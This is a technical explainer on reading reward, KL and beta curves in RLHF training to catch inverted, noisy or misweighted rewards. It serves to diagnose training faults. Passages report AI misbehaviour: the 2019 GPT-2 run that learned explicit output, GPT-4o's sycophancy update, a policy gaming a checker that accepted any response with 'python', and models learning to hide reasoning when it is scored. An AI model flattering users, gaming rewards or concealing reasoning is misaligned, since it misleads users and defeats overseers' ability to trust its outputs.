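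In *AeSlides* (2026), a model learned to lay out presentation slides, and its total reward rose steadily on both training and evaluation sets. In a version trained without the KL term, the KL climbed rapidly and the designs converged on a few conservative patterns, although the reward could end up higher. Korbak and colleagues predict this outcome, since without a penalty the best policy produces only the highest-scoring responses. The frontier also predicts a higher score at a higher KL. The fitted curves of gold reward address whether the extra score is worth having.

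*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) includes a run on predicting hospital readmissions. The success rate on hard cases rose from about 8% to 19% and then levelled off, while KL stayed at or below 0.20. The published curves can mislead readers about which measure moved first, because the success rates are smoothed with a moving average that lags a steady trend by about 99 rounds, while the one used for KL lags by about 19. KL would therefore appear to move first even if the two had moved together.

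### When the software adjusts beta

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold KL near a target adjusts beta after each update:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If KL is above the target, beta goes up and the penalty pulls the policy back. Because the error is limited, beta changes by at most 2% per update and takes at least 35 updates to double. KL at three times the target raises beta no faster than KL at 1.2 times the target. The limit keeps a single noisy reading from upsetting the run, but it also makes the controller slow.

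The slow adjustment of beta matters most at the start of training. KL starts at zero, so beta falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 50 updates, beta drops to 36% of its initial value, and KL is likely to overshoot the target before beta recovers.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported a run with this kind of overshoot in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using an adaptive controller with a KL target of 6 nats and an initial beta of 0.2. Standard PPO traced a hook on a chart of reward against KL, because KL rose too far and then fell back as the run converged. Reward and KL rose more steadily with their own method, which spreads the reward over the tokens of a response.

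Chan and colleagues attribute the hook to the optimisation pushing KL too high. The controller may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation because it was also on for their own method. They warn that a rule that stops training when KL passes a threshold may end such a run too early. The hook also makes the slope harder to interpret, because the slope turns negative if the score keeps rising while KL comes back down, even though both changes are improvements.

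Once the controller holds KL at the target, the KL curve is flat, so beta is the curve to watch. In a converged run, beta should settle at the score gained per additional nat of KL at the target. If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, a target of 8 nats corresponds to a beta of 0.25.

If beta keeps rising while KL stays flat, the controller is applying an ever stronger penalty to hold the policy in place. The policy has probably found a way to get more score per nat of KL, which may be a real improvement or an exploit in the reward. If beta falls towards zero, the incentive from the score is too weak to move the policy as far as the KL target. At 2% per update, beta falls to a thousandth of its value in about 340 updates, which leaves almost no penalty.

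A changing beta also makes the penalised reward hard to interpret. With the score at 3 and KL at 8 nats, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the penalised reward from 2.2 to 1.4, even if the policy has not changed. Separate plots of the score, KL and beta are better for these runs.

### The 0-to-10 rule

Hugging Face's training FAQ recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10, and people still cite that range. The sample settings on the same page limit responses to 32 tokens.

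| Run or guide | Response length | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style and sentiment | 24 tokens | targets of 6, 8 and 10 nats |
| Hugging Face, training FAQ | up to 32 tokens in the sample settings | 0 to 10 recommended |
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | from 20–30 to 140–160 tokens | target of 6 nats |
| Bai and colleagues, chat assistant | varied | typically below 100 nats |

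Ten nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 nats per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token response would total about 310 nats, and holding it to 10 nats would allow only 0.01 per token. Chan and colleagues kept their target at 6 nats while varying the length of the reviews, so the target allowed the longest reviews about a sixth as much KL per token as the shortest. Standard PPO often failed at the longer lengths. The smaller allowance can't be the only reason, because the methods that spread the reward over tokens stayed stable under the same target.

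Dividing KL by length doesn't produce a universal rule either, because the KL a task requires depends on what has to change. If a model already solves a problem 25% of the time, teaching it to solve that problem every time takes at least 1.39 nats, whether the solution has 30 tokens or 3,000. Teaching it a format that the reference uses once in a million responses takes at least 13.8 nats, which is outside the recommended range even if nothing else about the text changes. Actual runs exceed these minimums because training also changes wording that doesn't affect the score, and longer responses leave more room for such changes.

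The recommended range of 0 to 10 is far too loose to be useful for the hospital run. Raising the average success rate from 8% to 19% requires at least 0.06 nats per response, so a KL of 0.20 per response would be reasonable, and a reading of 9 would be surprising even though it falls within the range. If the 0.20 were an average per token, a 300-token response would total 60 nats. An engineer needs to know the unit before applying any range, and the best comparison is an earlier sound run on the same task, with the same reference policy and similar response lengths. The 0-to-10 range remains reasonable for short continuations like those in the FAQ's example.

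## Would an inverted reward show up in the curves?

An inverted reward gives the best responses the lowest scores, so training steadily makes the policy worse. If the sign flips after the software records the score, the score curve drops far below its starting point. If it flips before, the curve rises as it would in a sound run. The KL curve looks much the same in both cases.

### Equal KL in both directions

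In the normal-score model, suppose the reference policy's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.25. Under the correct reward, the best policy averages 5 points at a KL of 8 nats. Reversing the sign of the reward changes the best policy to ρ(y|x) × exp(−r(x, y)/β), rescaled. This shifts the scores four points down instead of up, so the average is −3. KL depends on the square of the shift, so it is still 8 nats.

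The symmetry also holds throughout idealised training, so the two KL curves would coincide. KL reaches 2 nats when the policy trained on the correct reward has gained 2 points, or when the policy trained on the inverted reward has lost 2 points.

The curves for a correct and an inverted reward can differ when the scores aren't symmetric. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 25% of the time, and a checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the correct reward raises the success rate to 71% at a KL of 0.47 nats. If the program gives 1 for wrong answers instead, the best policy fails 96% of the time at a KL of 0.16 nats. Even failing every time takes 0.29 nats, because the reference policy already failed on most attempts. An inverted reward on hard problems may therefore produce an unusually low KL, which few engineers would think to investigate.

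### Flips before and after the logging point

A training program computes a score, writes it to the log and passes it to the optimiser, often through several other functions. The table shows how the normal-score example would look if the reward were inverted at either of two places in the program. The last column uses the logged score, regardless of what the optimiser receives.

| Where the sign flips | True quality | Logged score | Logged penalised reward |
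|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 3 |
| After the logging point | 1 → −3 | 1 → −3 | 1 → −5 |
| Inside the scorer | 1 → −3 | −1 → 3 | −1 → 1 |

If the reward's sign flips after the logging point, the logged scores are correct, but they fall because the optimiser pushes the wrong way. Falling scores have other causes too, such as a learning rate so high that updates damage the policy at random. The size of the fall helps to distinguish these causes. Mroueh's limit on score gains applies equally to losses if the lower tail of the scores is no fatter than a normal distribution's, so with σ = 1 no policy can lose more than √(2 × KL) points. Random damage should use up much of the KL on changes that barely affect the score. A policy that has lost 4 points at 8 nats is at the limit, which random damage is very unlikely to cause.

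If the sign is flipped inside the scorer, the optimiser trains on the inverted score and the log records that same score. The score gains 4 points and the penalised reward gains 2, as in the sound run. The run therefore passes the test Hugging Face recommends, which is that the penalised reward keeps going up. It also passes the comparison of slope with beta, because the score is still gaining β points per extra nat when training converges. The value loss looks normal too, because PPO's value model learns to predict inverted rewards as easily as correct ones. Only the starting score differs, at −1 instead of 1.

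Other parts of the reward can reveal the flip. TRL's PPO trainer can subtract a fixed amount from the score of any response that doesn't finish with an end-of-text token. If the sign flips after this subtraction, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the policy learns to keep writing until it hits the length limit. TRL logs the number of end-of-text tokens, and that curve would fall towards zero. If the flip is inside the reward model, the penalty keeps its sign, and the policy learns to write complete but bad responses.

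The same reasoning applies to runs with several reward functions. Hugging Face's example GRPO settings for training a reasoning model combine a reward for accuracy with one for format. Flipping the combined reward would ruin both, and the broken format would be easy to see, but flipping only the accuracy reward would produce well-formatted wrong answers. In general, a flip is harder to detect the earlier it occurs in the reward calculation.

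### Swapped preference labels

The reward can be inverted as early as the preference data. A dataset might use 1 to mean that the first response won, while the training code treats 1 as the winner's zero-based index, which points to the second response. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to the responses people rejected.

Reward models trained on pairs usually give response A a probability of beating response B of

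P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If every pair in the data is swapped, −r gives each swapped choice the same probability that r gave the original one. The reward model can therefore fit the swapped data just as well, and ends up with roughly the correct reward multiplied by −1.

Validation does not catch swapped preference labels if the validation labels are swapped too, which is a danger when the same script prepares both sets. Suppose a correctly trained reward model agrees with 70% of held-out choices. A model trained on swapped labels would agree with 70% of the swapped held-out choices, so its validation report would look identical, although it would agree with only 30% of the real choices. If only the training labels are swapped, validation accuracy would be 30%, far below the 50% expected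 from guessing, so the error would be obvious before reinforcement learning begins.

The policy's curves then look normal. In the example, the logged score would rise by 4 points at a KL of 8 nats while true quality fell by 4. The starting score doesn't help detect the inversion either, because the formula for P uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the reward model's training. A newly trained reward model can give the reference policy an average score of −1, 1 or 40, whether or not the reward is inverted.

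An AI judge can cause the same problem without any preference data. If its instructions ask for a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and the training code treats the rating as a score, the policy learns to earn fives. (A swap in only part of the data is a different fault, which weakens the reward before it inverts it.)

### How normalisation hides the starting value

The starting value is informative only if engineers know what to expect, for instance because they have used the same reward model before. Normalisation usually removes even this clue.

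In the example, Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation subtracts 1 from every score, so a sound run goes from 0 to 4. If the scorer's sign is wrong, the raw mean starts at −1, normalisation adds 1, and the logged score again goes from 0 to 4. If the sign is flipped after normalisation, the score still starts at 0, because the negative of 0 is 0.

An inverted reward can still show up in the curve's starting value if the software subtracts a mean stored from an earlier measurement. Suppose the stored mean is 1 and a bug then flips the raw scores. The raw mean becomes −1, the software still subtracts 1, and the curve starts at −2 instead of 0. A jump like this between two runs with the same reward model is a strong warning, but repeating the normalisation removes it.

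GRPO also normalises rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. For one right answer and three wrong ones, correct scoring gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Inverted scoring gives −1.73 and +0.58. The average advantage is zero in both cases, so a chart of it would be flat whether the policy was learning to solve the problems or to fail them. Some PPO code, such as the open-source training library verl, similarly standardises advantages across a whole batch before each update. Normalisation removes the level of the reward but doesn't correct a wrong sign, because it preserves the reversed order of the responses.

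The raw scores can still reveal an inverted reward if the software logs them and their level is interpretable, as with a checking program whose average score is a success rate. If a model solves about 25% of a set of problems in ordinary testing but starts its training run at 75%, someone should look at the checker. This evidence is weaker when the true rate is near 50%, because inversion then barely changes the starting score.

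### Reversing the KL penalty

The penalised reward adds the score and subtracts the KL penalty, and a bug can reverse either sign. Scores in this table are true scores, before any sign flip.

| Score term | KL penalty | True score | KL | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | rises, then levels off | rises, then levels off | fluent and good |
| reversed | correct | falls, then levels off | rises, then levels off | fluent and bad |
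| correct | reversed | rises, at least at first | keeps climbing | high-scoring but incoherent |
| reversed | reversed | falls | keeps climbing | incoherent |

A reversed KL penalty can show up in the KL curve, although a reversed score cannot. In the normal-score model, a policy that has gained d points has a KL of d²/2. With the correct penalty, the next point of score adds 1 − βd to the penalised reward. At β = 0.25 this reaches zero when d is 4, so KL levels off at 8 nats. With the penalty reversed, the next point adds 1 + βd, which at 8 nats is twice its starting value, so KL keeps climbing. Early in training the difference between the two curves is small, because KL barely changes near the reference policy.

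A large enough reversed penalty can also pull the policy away from high scores. In the toy example, the reference policy continued "The film was" with "wonderful" 40% of the time and "long" 20% of the time, and the words scored 1 and 0. With a reversed penalty, always choosing a word gives a total of its score plus β × log(1/ρ), where ρ is its reference probability. At β = 1, the total is 1.92 for "wonderful" and 1.61 for "long". At β = 2, "long" has the higher total, 3.22 to 2.83, because the reference used it less often.

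Real text allows much rarer tokens. A sequence of 24 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in a million, has a KL of about 330 nats. At β = 0.1, that would add 33 points to the reward, far more than any plausible gain from a score with a standard deviation of 1, so training would push the policy toward gibberish.

An adaptive controller would make this worse. Once KL passed its target, the controller would raise beta, and with the sign reversed, that would push KL even higher. Neither curve would then level off. Lambert notes that teams that use a penalty have since returned to a small fixed beta, so this feedback is less likely in current runs.

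Whether a sign error reverses both the reward score and the KL penalty depends on the algorithm. In PPO, where the penalty is part of the reward, a stray minus sign on the combined reward reverses both terms and produces incoherent text. In standard GRPO, where the KL term is in the loss, a minus sign on the score leaves the penalty working and produces fluent but bad text, with a normal KL curve. Separating the terms is convenient for engineers, but they lose the incoherent text that would have alerted them to the error.

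### A reversed penalty in published code

A sign error of this kind appears in the code of TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.rlhf*, from version 0.7, contains a component that adds a KL term to the reward. Its description says that it keeps the policy close to its original configuration. The code computes the k1 estimate of KL and then returns

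reward + coefficient × KL

The coefficient is 1 by default, so each nat of divergence adds 1 to the reward. A user would have to supply a negative coefficient to get the described behaviour. The example in the documentation tests only that the component has changed the reward, so it passes with either sign.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.llm*, from version 0.8, has a minus sign in the same place. By version 0.11, PyTorch had deprecated the component and recommended a replacement. A run using the older code with its default setting should have shown a KL curve that kept accelerating. Someone who trusted the description might have looked for the cause in the learning rate instead.

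The KL-penalty curve in TRL's log also needs care because its sign depends on the version. An early report on the library, Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same positive sign as Hugging Face's current documentation.

You can tell which convention a particular version follows from a single logged step. Suppose the score is 3.0, KL is 10 nats and β is 0.05.

| Logged penalty | Logged penalised reward | Meaning |
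|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | matches the current documentation |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | same calculation, negated penalty |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 3.5 | the software adds the penalty instead of subtracting it |

This tests only the arithmetic behind the log, and the optimiser may receive its rewards from a different line of code. The short run with a much larger beta reveals a reversed penalty as well as one that has no effect, because KL climbs faster when the penalty is reversed.

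### The 2019 sign flip

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations when a code refactor introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English instead of the gibberish they would normally have expected, while training pushed it towards negative sentiment.

Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

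Their account of the two flips is slightly puzzling. If each sign in the formula for R had flipped once, the policy would have gained reward by moving away from the reference, and its text should have become incoherent. The most likely explanation, inferred from the fluent output, is that the bug negated the whole of R, including the penalty, and also flipped the penalty separately, which restored its proper effect. If so, the second error made the first one worse, because it kept the text fluent enough to be offensive. OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats their account without showing the code.

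A working KL penalty can still allow explicit text. At the cheerful style's target of 10 nats, a policy can switch entirely to any kind of continuation that the reference policy produces at least once in 22,000 attempts. Explicit passages may well be that common in a model trained on books, while strings of repeated adverbs are presumably far rarer. The LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* similarly suggests that the KL term prevents random gibberish but does little to restrict the purposes that fluent text can serve.

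The 2019 paper does not report the score and KL curves for this run, so any description of them is a reconstruction. If the run used the usual controller, KL probably rose to about 10 nats and stayed there, as in a sound run. The score would have started at 0 because it was normalised. If the team logged the reward model's output before the flip, the score would have fallen, by up to about 4.5 points if scores were normally distributed, and an automatic alarm on a falling score could have stopped the run overnight. If they logged it after the flip, the score would have risen and the alarm would not have gone off.

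The logged score might have risen more than usual, which an engineer could easily have taken for an unusually successful run. If one reference continuation in a thousand was explicit and scored 8 points below average, a policy that wrote only such continuations would raise the inverted score by 8 points at a KL of 6.9 nats. The limit for normally distributed scores at that KL is 3.7 points.

The team also measured how often people preferred the current policy to the reference policy, which did not depend on the sign of the reward. Throughout training, they sent labellers sets of four continuations, two from each policy. In a sound run for the cheerful style, people preferred the trained policy 88% of the time. With the reward inverted, this figure should have fallen close to zero. OpenAI says labels typically came back in about 30 minutes during online data collection, so the evidence could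 have arrived while the policy was still training.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run. Careful labelling alone could not have fixed the inverted reward. If the team was retraining the reward model on new labels during the run, as it did in some experiments, honest low ratings would have made that model better at recognising explicit text, and the inverted reward would have favoured such text more strongly.

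## Would a partly wrong or random reward show up?

A partly wrong or random reward shows up clearly only when the score does not depend on the response, because the score curve then stays flat. With most other faults, the curve still rises as it would in a sound run, though sometimes more slowly. The table shows the pattern to expect from each fault if the software logs the same score it trains on.

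| Fault | Logged score | KL | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every response | flat | near zero | unchanged |
| Random score | flat apart from noise | drifts upwards | no change expected, but it can rise or fall |
| Random errors in the labels | rises more slowly | lower if there is a penalty | rises more slowly |
| Score inverted on one class of prompts | normal | normal | falls on that class |
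| Score read at the wrong token | anything from flat to normal | anything from flat to normal | depends on the token |
| Too much weight on one component | rises, often by more | rises | other components gain less or fall |

### Scores that ignore the response

A checker that crashes and always returns 0 gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so the policy doesn't move. The reward curve stays flat, as it would if the checker worked but the problems were too hard for the policy.

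A constant reward can still move the policy under PPO. The value model needs time to learn the constant, and until then its prediction errors act as small random rewards. Standardising advantages across a batch scales even tiny errors up to the usual size, so KL can rise even though the score never changes.

If a coin toss decides the reward, the logged average stays near 0.5 whatever the policy writes. Each update favours the responses that happened to win, which raises KL, but the updates should cancel out on average.

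A score read at the wrong token can behave in either way. Reward models built on language models can output a number at every token, but training normally fits only the number at the end of the response. If the software reads the last token of the prompt instead, all responses to that prompt get the same score and GRPO learns nothing. The average score may still vary between batches as the prompts change, which makes the fault look like noise. Reading one token too early may do little harm. If the software reads the padding after short responses, the score may depend on the amount of padding, so the policy could learn to make its responses longer or shorter.

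### Random errors in the labels

Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong, and a bug flips each verdict with probability p. If the policy's true accuracy is a, the logged accuracy is

p + (1 − 2p)a

At p = 0.2, a true rise from 0.40 to 0.80 appears in the log as a rise from 0.44 to 0.68, which is slower but looks ordinary. Even a policy that never made a mistake would score only 0.80 in the log.

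Real checkers usually accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. If those rates are f and g, and the true accuracy is a, the logged accuracy is f + (1 − f − g)a. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J = 1 − f − g. In its model of training, noise mainly slows learning when J is positive. Learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative.

The table applies the formula to several checkers. The error rates for the rule-based checker and the language-model judge come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Both rates were measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

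| Checker | f | g | J | Logged at a = 0.40 | Logged at a = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% of verdicts flipped | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Language-model judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full inversion | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

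The judge's curve starts 14 points too high and shows only half the true improvement. A team that knows the error rates can subtract f from the logged accuracy and divide by J to recover the true accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction for the reward itself. If 20% of verdicts were flipped, a verdict of "right" would count as 1.33 and "wrong" as −0.33, so right answers would average 1 and wrong answers 0. The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.

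Random errors also weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty. A right answer earns on average only J points more than a wrong one, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. For the problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, randomly flipping 20% of rewards lowers the best policy's success rate at β = 0.5 from 71% to 53%, and its KL from 0.47 to 0.17 nats. The slope of logged score against KL still ends at β, so that test does not detect the fault.

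In practice the damage varies a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4 and learning should in theory only slow down. In El Mansouri's experiments, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

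The effect also depends on whether the errors fall on single responses or whole groups. In Plesner's experiments, flipping the rewards of 10% of single responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping those of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. GRPO's normalisation may explain the difference. If all eight responses in a group are correct, they produce no update, whether the rewards are clean or all flipped. Flipping only one reward gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

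The same arithmetic applies to preference data. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and a bug swaps 20% of the labels. A then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the score gap that best fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. A reward model trained on these labels still ranks A first, but its scores are closer together, so the policy moves less from the reference at the same beta. If the bug swaps more than half the labels, the ranking reverses.

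### Maths scores that rose under random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards could produce large gains in maths, even though by this reasoning they should teach a policy nothing about it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same maths questions in each run, changing only the reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

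| A response earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the majority of 64 earlier answers from the model | 27.1 |
| it matches an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To make the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues took the model's own majority answers, kept the questions where they were wrong, and rewarded responses that matched them. This was not a sign flip, because most wrong answers still scored 0. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, and that earning the reward still required the model to give a readable answer.

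Random rewards also produced eventual gains of 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward of 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5, although at different speeds. When the probability was zero, nothing changed. A probability of 0.001 can still have an effect because GRPO magnifies rare rewards. In a group of 16 responses, a single 1 among fifteen zeros becomes an advantage of +3.87.

The score curve of the coin-toss run must have stayed near 0.5, because the reward ignored the responses. Someone watching only that curve would have concluded that the model was learning nothing, even though its MATH-500 results improved enough to make the reward appear to be working.

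The gains depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B improved with all the non-random rewards, including the incorrect one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than all the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

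### Explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run it, and those solutions were correct far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

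The team proposes that a random reward could strengthen a habit through GRPO's clipping. With a typical limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping therefore leaves more room for what the model already tends to write. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards gave no robust improvement, though results varied widely between random seeds.

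Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect of random rewards to the algorithm. When they trained the same model on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO does, accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, accuracy rose with one seed and fell with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start.

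Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping provides a meaningful learning signal. They base this on limits they derive for the size of its bias, though they find that clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. In their account, a model that is usually right has few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training harms it less. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models.

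*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, attributing the gains mainly to MATH-500 problems in Qwen's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that incorrect rewards also help Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. It treats this as further evidence of memorisation, although the signs of memorisation were weaker in Qwen3.

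The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, supports this criticism. It found that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did.

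Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, controlled for several of these explanations. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more curated text. Both checkpoints learned from the same stored responses and the same random rewards, then answered newly generated arithmetic problems, which they couldn't have memorised.

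| Source of the responses | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The difference within each row must come from the model being trained, because it can't come from which answers happened to be rewarded. One run of the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%, but the means over 16 runs show that this was exceptional. In another experiment, the team replaced the maths questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly, but only when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. This fits the idea that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, though memorised tests probably still inflated the MATH-500 results.

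Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. A rising benchmark score is weak evidence that the reward is correct, especially with a Qwen model and an old benchmark. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control. If the real reward raises the score no more than a random reward does, the improvement can't be credited to the real reward.

### Errors on one class of prompts

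A reward can be right on most prompts and completely wrong on a few, for example because one dataset stores its labels the other way round. Suppose the reward is inverted on 5% of prompts, and the best policy gains 4 points on each prompt at a KL of 8 nats. The logged gain is 4 everywhere, including on the affected prompts. Under a correct score, the average gain would be

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.6

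The KL and reward curves look exactly as they would in a sound run. Splitting the logged score by prompt type wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the inverted class also shows a gain of 4. Even with a correct score, the team could miss the problem if it looked only at the average, since a shortfall of 0.4 is easy to blame on an unlucky seed.

This assumes that the policy can recognise the affected prompts. If the faulty 5% all come from one language or subject, the policy can learn to answer those badly and the rest well. If they are scattered at random, it can't distinguish them from the rest, and the errors act more like label noise. That may be why Qwen2.5-7B coped with reversed rewards on 40% of questions.

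Existing checkers fail on particular kinds of question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of maths checkers in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in maths but only 35% to 58% in general science. If a training run mixed maths and science questions, the reward from these checkers would understate progress in science and give the policy less to learn from on those questions.

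Errors that depend on the response are more dangerous than errors that depend on the prompt, because the policy controls only the response. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with a checker that accepted any response containing "python" solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The logged score in such a run would approach 1. KL might not look alarming either, because if 1% of the reference policy's responses already contain the word, using it every time requires only 4.6 nats. In the same experiments, the policy didn't exploit the faulty rule when it worked only half the time.

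### A mixed reward with the wrong weights

Many rewards are weighted sums of several scores. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5, and the two scores are independent and normally distributed with σ = 1. At a KL of 10 nats, the best policy gains 4 points in accuracy and 2 in style, so the combined score rises by 5.

If a misplaced decimal point raises the weight on style to 5, the best policy at the same KL gains 4.4 points in style but only 0.9 in accuracy. The combined score rises by 22.8, which looks like a much better run, but the larger rise comes almost entirely from the larger weight. The team could spot the problem by plotting accuracy and style separately, provided it knew roughly how much accuracy usually improves. If the two scores conflicted, accuracy could even fall.

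In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

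OpenAI doesn't describe a coding error, so the rewards may have worked as written. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released it. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure.

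The account doesn't mention KL or reward curves. The combined reward probably rose normally, since training optimised it. A separate curve for the primary signal might have shown a smaller gain than in earlier updates, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Text the reward should not have seen

The score can also be wrong because the scorer receives the wrong text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers don't score this reasoning, because a model rewarded for it may learn to write reasoning that scores well and hide the rest.

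Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which this separation failed. In the most recent, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Redwood Research, went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed the chains of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of the run.

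An error of this kind could easily fail to show up in either curve. If seeing the reasoning affected 8% of responses and changed their scores by half a point on average, the mean score would move by only 0.04 points.

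## Why can the reward keep rising while quality falls?

The reward can keep rising while quality falls because training makes the policy produce more of the responses that score higher than they deserve. This can happen without bugs or bad data, since every reward model and every judge misjudges some responses. The logged reward rises whether the policy writes better responses or just more overrated ones. Because training maximises this same quantity, a rising curve is good evidence that the optimiser works but much weaker evidence that the responses have improved.

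To separate reward from quality, researchers score the same responses twice, once with the proxy reward, which training maximises, and once with the gold reward. The gold reward is a better measure of quality, such as human preference or a much stronger judge, and the policy never trains on it. Overoptimization is the stage of a run when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

### How training selects for errors

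Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error. Among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and at a KL of 8 nats the policy with the highest average score gains 5.7 points, half from quality and half from error. The errors averaged zero at the start of the run, but training has favoured responses whose errors happened to be positive.

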